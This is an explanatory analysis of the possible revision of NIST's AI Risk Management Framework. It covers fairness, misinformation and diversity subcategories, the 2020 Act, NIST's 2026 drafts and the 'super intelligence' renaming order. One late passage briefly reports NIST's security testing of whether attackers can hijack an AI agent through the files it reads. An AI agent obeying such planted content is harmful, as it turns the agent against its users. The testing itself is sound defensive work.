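NIST could take the directive literally and delete only the terms it names. In AI RMF 1.0, it would reword Govern 3, the appendix and a few sentences elsewhere. It could drop demographics from Govern 3.1 and keep disciplines, experience and expertise. Almost nothing would change for the lender, which would still compare its approval rates of 60% and 45% under Measure 2.11 and record the gap. In the profile, NIST could likewise replace "misinformation" with "false or misleading content" and keep every action.

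A deeper revision would delete whole subcategories. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 are the obvious candidates. Measure 2.12 would also be a candidate if NIST took "climate change" to include the environment in general, and so would Measure 2.11 if NIST took DEI to include fairness. At most, NIST would delete four of the 72 subcategories. It would need to avoid deleting all of Govern 3, because that category also contains Govern 3.2, which covers people's roles in using and overseeing AI systems and has nothing to do with diversity. The lender needs Govern 3.2 to settle which decisions belong to the loan officer.

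Without Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2, the lender would lose a reminder to check whether anyone on the team understands, say, how self-employed applicants earn money. Losing Measure 2.12 would matter little, since a loan-scoring model probably uses little electricity. It would matter more to a company that trains large models. The most serious loss for the lender would be Measure 2.11. The lender would still have to obey discrimination law, which it documents under Govern 1.1, and might well compare the two groups for that reason, but no single outcome in the Core would cover the comparison any more.

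The most extensive revision would drop the underlying risks. NIST would remove fairness from the trustworthiness characteristics and the environment from the things AI can harm. If NIST did the same in the profile, it would remove three of the twelve risks, and the 45 actions tagged only with those risks would lose their stated purpose. The remaining actions could stay because NIST also links them to other risks, such as privacy or security.

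The results for the lender's chatbot would be rather arbitrary. The lender would lose MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, because its only tag is "information integrity", but would keep MS-2.5-003, on checking sources and citations, because NIST tags it "confabulation". Of the five actions on bias under Measure 2.11, only MS-2.11-002 would remain, because it also has a tag for dangerous, violent or hateful content. That action is the most useful of the five, since it includes fairness assessments across groups.

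Dropping information integrity would also conflict with another part of the plan. The White House recommends that NIST consider developing its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline, because fake evidence could deny people justice in court. Records of where a video came from would help with that problem, and they are a large part of what NIST includes under information integrity.

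The directive's wording favours having NIST delete only the words themselves, since "references" are found in a text and the footnote identifies that text as AI RMF 1.0. But on that reading the instructions on misinformation and climate change have no effect, and people who write instructions usually intend each part to do something. The March changes to NIST's research agreements also suggest a broader aim. Alternatively, the drafters may simply not have searched the document for those terms. NIST could reasonably defend either rewording or deleting Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2. Dropping fairness would be much harder to defend, because Congress required NIST to cover it.

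### What the 2020 Act protects

Congress told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to develop the framework and update it periodically, in collaboration with public and private organisations. The House Science Committee (2026) cites this act alongside the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021. Congress also required common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, and listed explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. Only Congress can shorten that list, so the White House cannot do so through a policy plan.

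NIST therefore cannot remove fairness and bias from the framework altogether. The Act also requires guidance on assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, so defining fairness without an outcome for evaluating it would fit the law poorly. This is a good argument for keeping Measure 2.11 in some form, but not a conclusive one, because Congress did not specify any subcategories and NIST could merge this one into another.

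The Act protects little else that NIST might remove under the directive. Misinformation, workforce diversity and the environment are not on the list, so NIST could delete Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.12 without dropping a term that Congress named. Safety is on the list, but NIST could define it in a way that excludes the environment. The Act does not require a separate profile for generative AI, and Trump has revoked the order that did.

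Congress also left the content of the definitions to NIST. A revised framework could keep the words "bias" and "fairness" but define bias mainly as political slant and no longer connect fairness with equity. Because the framework is voluntary, it is unclear who could challenge such a definition in court. To follow Measure 2.11, the lender would still have to evaluate "fairness and bias," but it could test its chatbot for political opinions instead of comparing the two groups' approval rates.

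## How did people respond, and what has NIST done since?

NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, so the responses so far are to the directive itself. Critics say that deleting the terms is itself ideological, reduces attention to discrimination and false content, and harms NIST's standing as a neutral body. Supporters say the terms are political, invite censorship and don't belong in a technical standard. Some industry and legal commentators expect little practical change because anti-discrimination law still applies.

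### Is the deletion itself political?

The critics' best evidence is that NIST wrote version 1.0 after long public consultation, and the White House then told the agency to remove three subjects without identifying any errors. The White House did not argue, for example, that the diverse teams described in Govern 3.1 are worse at finding risks. This matters for NIST's standing because its guidance is voluntary, and a company has less reason to build a long-term programme on a text that may change with each president.

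Supporters can answer that NIST made a political choice when it included the terms. NIST cited no study for its claim about diverse teams, so a reader who doubted the claim had little reason to consider the text neutral. An administration also doesn't censor anyone by deciding what its own agency publishes, since companies can still choose their teams as they like.

That is a fair answer about a claim that lacks evidence. But it doesn't explain why NIST should delete the claim rather than test it, which a measurement agency is well placed to do.

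### Do the subjects belong in a technical document?

Supporters have a stronger case against Govern 3.1 than against most of the other passages. A team's demographics are not a property of an AI system, and no test of the lender's loan model would reveal them. But much of the Core isn't about the properties of AI systems either. Govern 2.3, for instance, is about executives taking responsibility, and nobody has asked NIST to remove it.

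The argument doesn't apply well to fairness. Anyone with the lender's records can calculate each group's approval rate, so the comparison under Measure 2.11 is among the most technical parts of the Core. People can disagree about whether a gap between groups is unfair, but they need those rates to judge it.

The worry about censorship mainly concerns the Generative AI Profile's advice on filtering false content. Critics of the directive can reply that the advice is voluntary and that much of what NIST calls misinformation doesn't express anyone's opinion. Suppose the lender's chatbot tells an applicant that the lender refused her because of a missed payment, when she never missed one. Correcting the chatbot does not restrict anyone's speech. A supporter of the directive could accept this and still ask NIST to cover such errors under confabulation, its separate heading for invented content,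 and to drop the advice that touches on public controversies. That would be a reasonable compromise, though the directive is not that specific.

### Would companies behave differently?

The commentators who expect little change argue that discrimination in lending is illegal whatever NIST publishes, and that the directive does not require companies to stop testing for it. They think a large bank with its own lawyers and a regulator supervising it would be foolish to stop comparing results across groups because NIST had changed a voluntary guide.

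The argument is weaker for a small company without specialist staff. Such a company can learn from the law what is prohibited, but the law is less help in finding out whether its model is breaking the rules. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. The gap in the lender's approval rates could easily be such a case. States and private plaintiffs can still act under some laws, but a company that thinks only about federal enforcement has less reason to look for the gap than it had in 2023.

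Anti-discrimination law also doesn't cover most false content or environmental impact. If NIST removed its advice on those subjects, companies would have to rely on a patchwork of other laws and their own judgement.

### The revision so far

On 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) briefed its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, on its AI work. The AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 actions, and officials included the directive to revise the framework among them, with its wording unchanged. On a slide about future work, they listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among the resources that would "advance Administration priorities".

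The slides gave no date for the revised framework and mentioned no workshop or draft. Other work under the plan was further along. NIST's schedule for its deepfake evaluation programme ran from a pilot working group early in the year to a first set of test materials in September.

By 19 June, NIST had put a notice on its overview page for the framework saying "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." The latest NIST pages known to mention the revision date from August and also describe it as in progress. No draft, comment period, timetable or final text was publicly known by early December 2026, though staff may have made further progress since August. Some unofficial websites describe a "version 1.1", but they are not evidence that NIST has written one.

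More than sixteen months have passed since the directive, which would be normal for a full rewrite, given that the original took 18 months. But read literally, the directive only requires rewording Govern 3 and a few other sentences, which NIST could do in days. NIST may therefore be planning a larger revision, or it may have put other work first.

NIST allowed 60 days for comments on one AI draft in August and 90 days on another in November. If it consults the public on the revised framework for a similar period, a draft released in December could not become final before February 2027.

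### What NIST issued in the meantime

The concept note of 7 April 2026 describes a planned profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST intends the profile to direct operators towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. An operator in Montana, where the law refers to the framework, might find this more useful than the general outcomes in the Core. But NIST is also revising the framework on which the profile is based, and if it renumbers or removes subcategories, it will have to adjust the profile to match.

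In July, NIST released draft templates for the documentation that AI developers publish about their systems and invited comments until 16 September. Buyers could use this documentation to find out how a developer tested a model.

The August draft, NIST AI 200-2, is titled "The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives, instead of one standard test for everybody. The comment period ran from 7 August to 6 October. Among other things, NIST asked reviewers which kinds of testing the method handles poorly and which parts to clarify, revise, remove or expand.

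The lender could use such a method to plan the group comparison under Measure 2.11. Because each organisation starts from its own objectives, the lender could also plan an assessment that leaves out fairness. NIST similarly let users of the framework set their own risk tolerance.

None of the directive's three terms appears in NIST's short description of the infrastructure profile, in its questions to reviewers of TEVV-Athlon or in ANSI's summary of that draft. This is only weak evidence that NIST is avoiding them, because even version 1.0 does not mention climate change or misinformation, so such short texts would be unlikely to.

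In its new work on AI agents, NIST has given priority to security. In the March briefing, it reported about 400 responses to its request for information on agent security and said that guidelines were coming. It had also built a simulated office system, with thousands of realistic files, to test whether attackers could hijack an agent through the material it reads. This work could fill a gap in the Core, but an agent can treat people unfairly even if no one has hijacked it.

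### Executive Order 14434 and "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump gave NIST another reason to rewrite the framework. His Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. According to the order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

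The order uses the new term "super intelligence" (SI) for whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) copies the legal definition, with "[Super]" in place of "artificial". The lender's loan model therefore counts as "super intelligence" in a federal report, even though it can only score applications. AI companies usually reserve "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical system that goes beyond human abilities.

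The order leaves existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier documents as they are unless someone amends them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The State Department likewise left legal language and historical records alone when it applied the order to its emails, speeches and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026).

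The legal definition could still change. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. Only Congress can enact one. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

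NIST started changing its language almost at once. Within days of the order, as Wiley reports, it had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to incorporate the new term. The change is easy to see in the drafts it released during the second half of the year:

| 2026 | Draft | Term | Comments close |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Templates for public-facing documentation | AI | 16 September |
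| 7 August | AI 200-2, designing evaluations | AI | 6 October |
| 22 October | SP 800-221r1, technology risk across an organisation | Super intelligence | 7 December |
| 9 November | SP 2400-102, attacks on machine learning | SI | 18 December |
| 24 November | SP 2400-801, evaluating uplift | SI | 22 February 2027 |

The October draft mentions super intelligence only in passing. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists it among risk fields that include privacy and supply chains. The November drafts are about the technology itself. NIST (2026) describes the first as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". The second, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a system.

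The changeover is incomplete. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft on attacks, uses "SI systems" in its summary but keeps "artificial intelligence" among its keywords. Other agencies are mixing the terms too. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

### New names for the centre and the consortium

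The Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and NIST still used that name in its March 2026 briefing. By 24 November, NIST was calling the centre CAISSI, presumably because of the order on super intelligence.

The associated consortium also dropped "AI Safety Institute" from its name and is now the NIST AI Consortium. More than 290 organisations had joined by March 2026, when a NIST briefing listed a "re-envisioned" consortium and the revised framework as work still to come. The briefing did not explain how the consortium would change. The Action Plan calls for the consortium to help develop new ways of measuring AI, so its members could well influence the tests that companies use under Measure, whether or not the Core's wording changes.

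### What the order means for the framework

AI RMF 1.0 can keep its title and text, because NIST issued it before the order. A revised version would be a new agency document, and the November drafts suggest that NIST would use "SI" in it. NIST might also change the document's number, since it used "SP 2400" instead of the "AI" series for those two drafts. It has some discretion over the title, because the 2020 Act calls for a framework for trustworthy "artificial intelligence systems". NIST could use "SI" in the text and explain once that it means the same as the Act's term.

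The definition needs more care. Version 1.0 covers systems that produce outputs "such as" predictions, recommendations or decisions, which plainly includes a chatbot's text. The legal definition behind "SI" lists those three outputs without "such as" and refers to human-defined objectives. If NIST copied it, a company could argue that the framework doesn't cover some generative systems, or agents that set their own intermediate goals. That argument would probably fail, but NIST can prevent it by keeping the broader wording.

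A new title could also mislead people. A lender that sees a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework" might reasonably assume it is meant for the most advanced laboratories, not for a loan model. Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, since state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires still use "AI". If the lender's contract requires a vendor to follow the latest "NIST AI Risk Management Framework", a renamed successor would very likely count, but it would be safer for the lender to confirm this in writing. NIST could settle the question for both contracts and state laws by stating in the new version that it replaces AI RMF 1.0.

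The renaming would also make the changes under the 2025 directive harder to find. "AI" occurs throughout version 1.0, so replacing it would alter nearly every page, and a reader comparing the two texts could easily miss the deletion of a single subcategory such as Measure 2.12. NIST's version control table would help only if it recorded deletions separately from changes in terminology.
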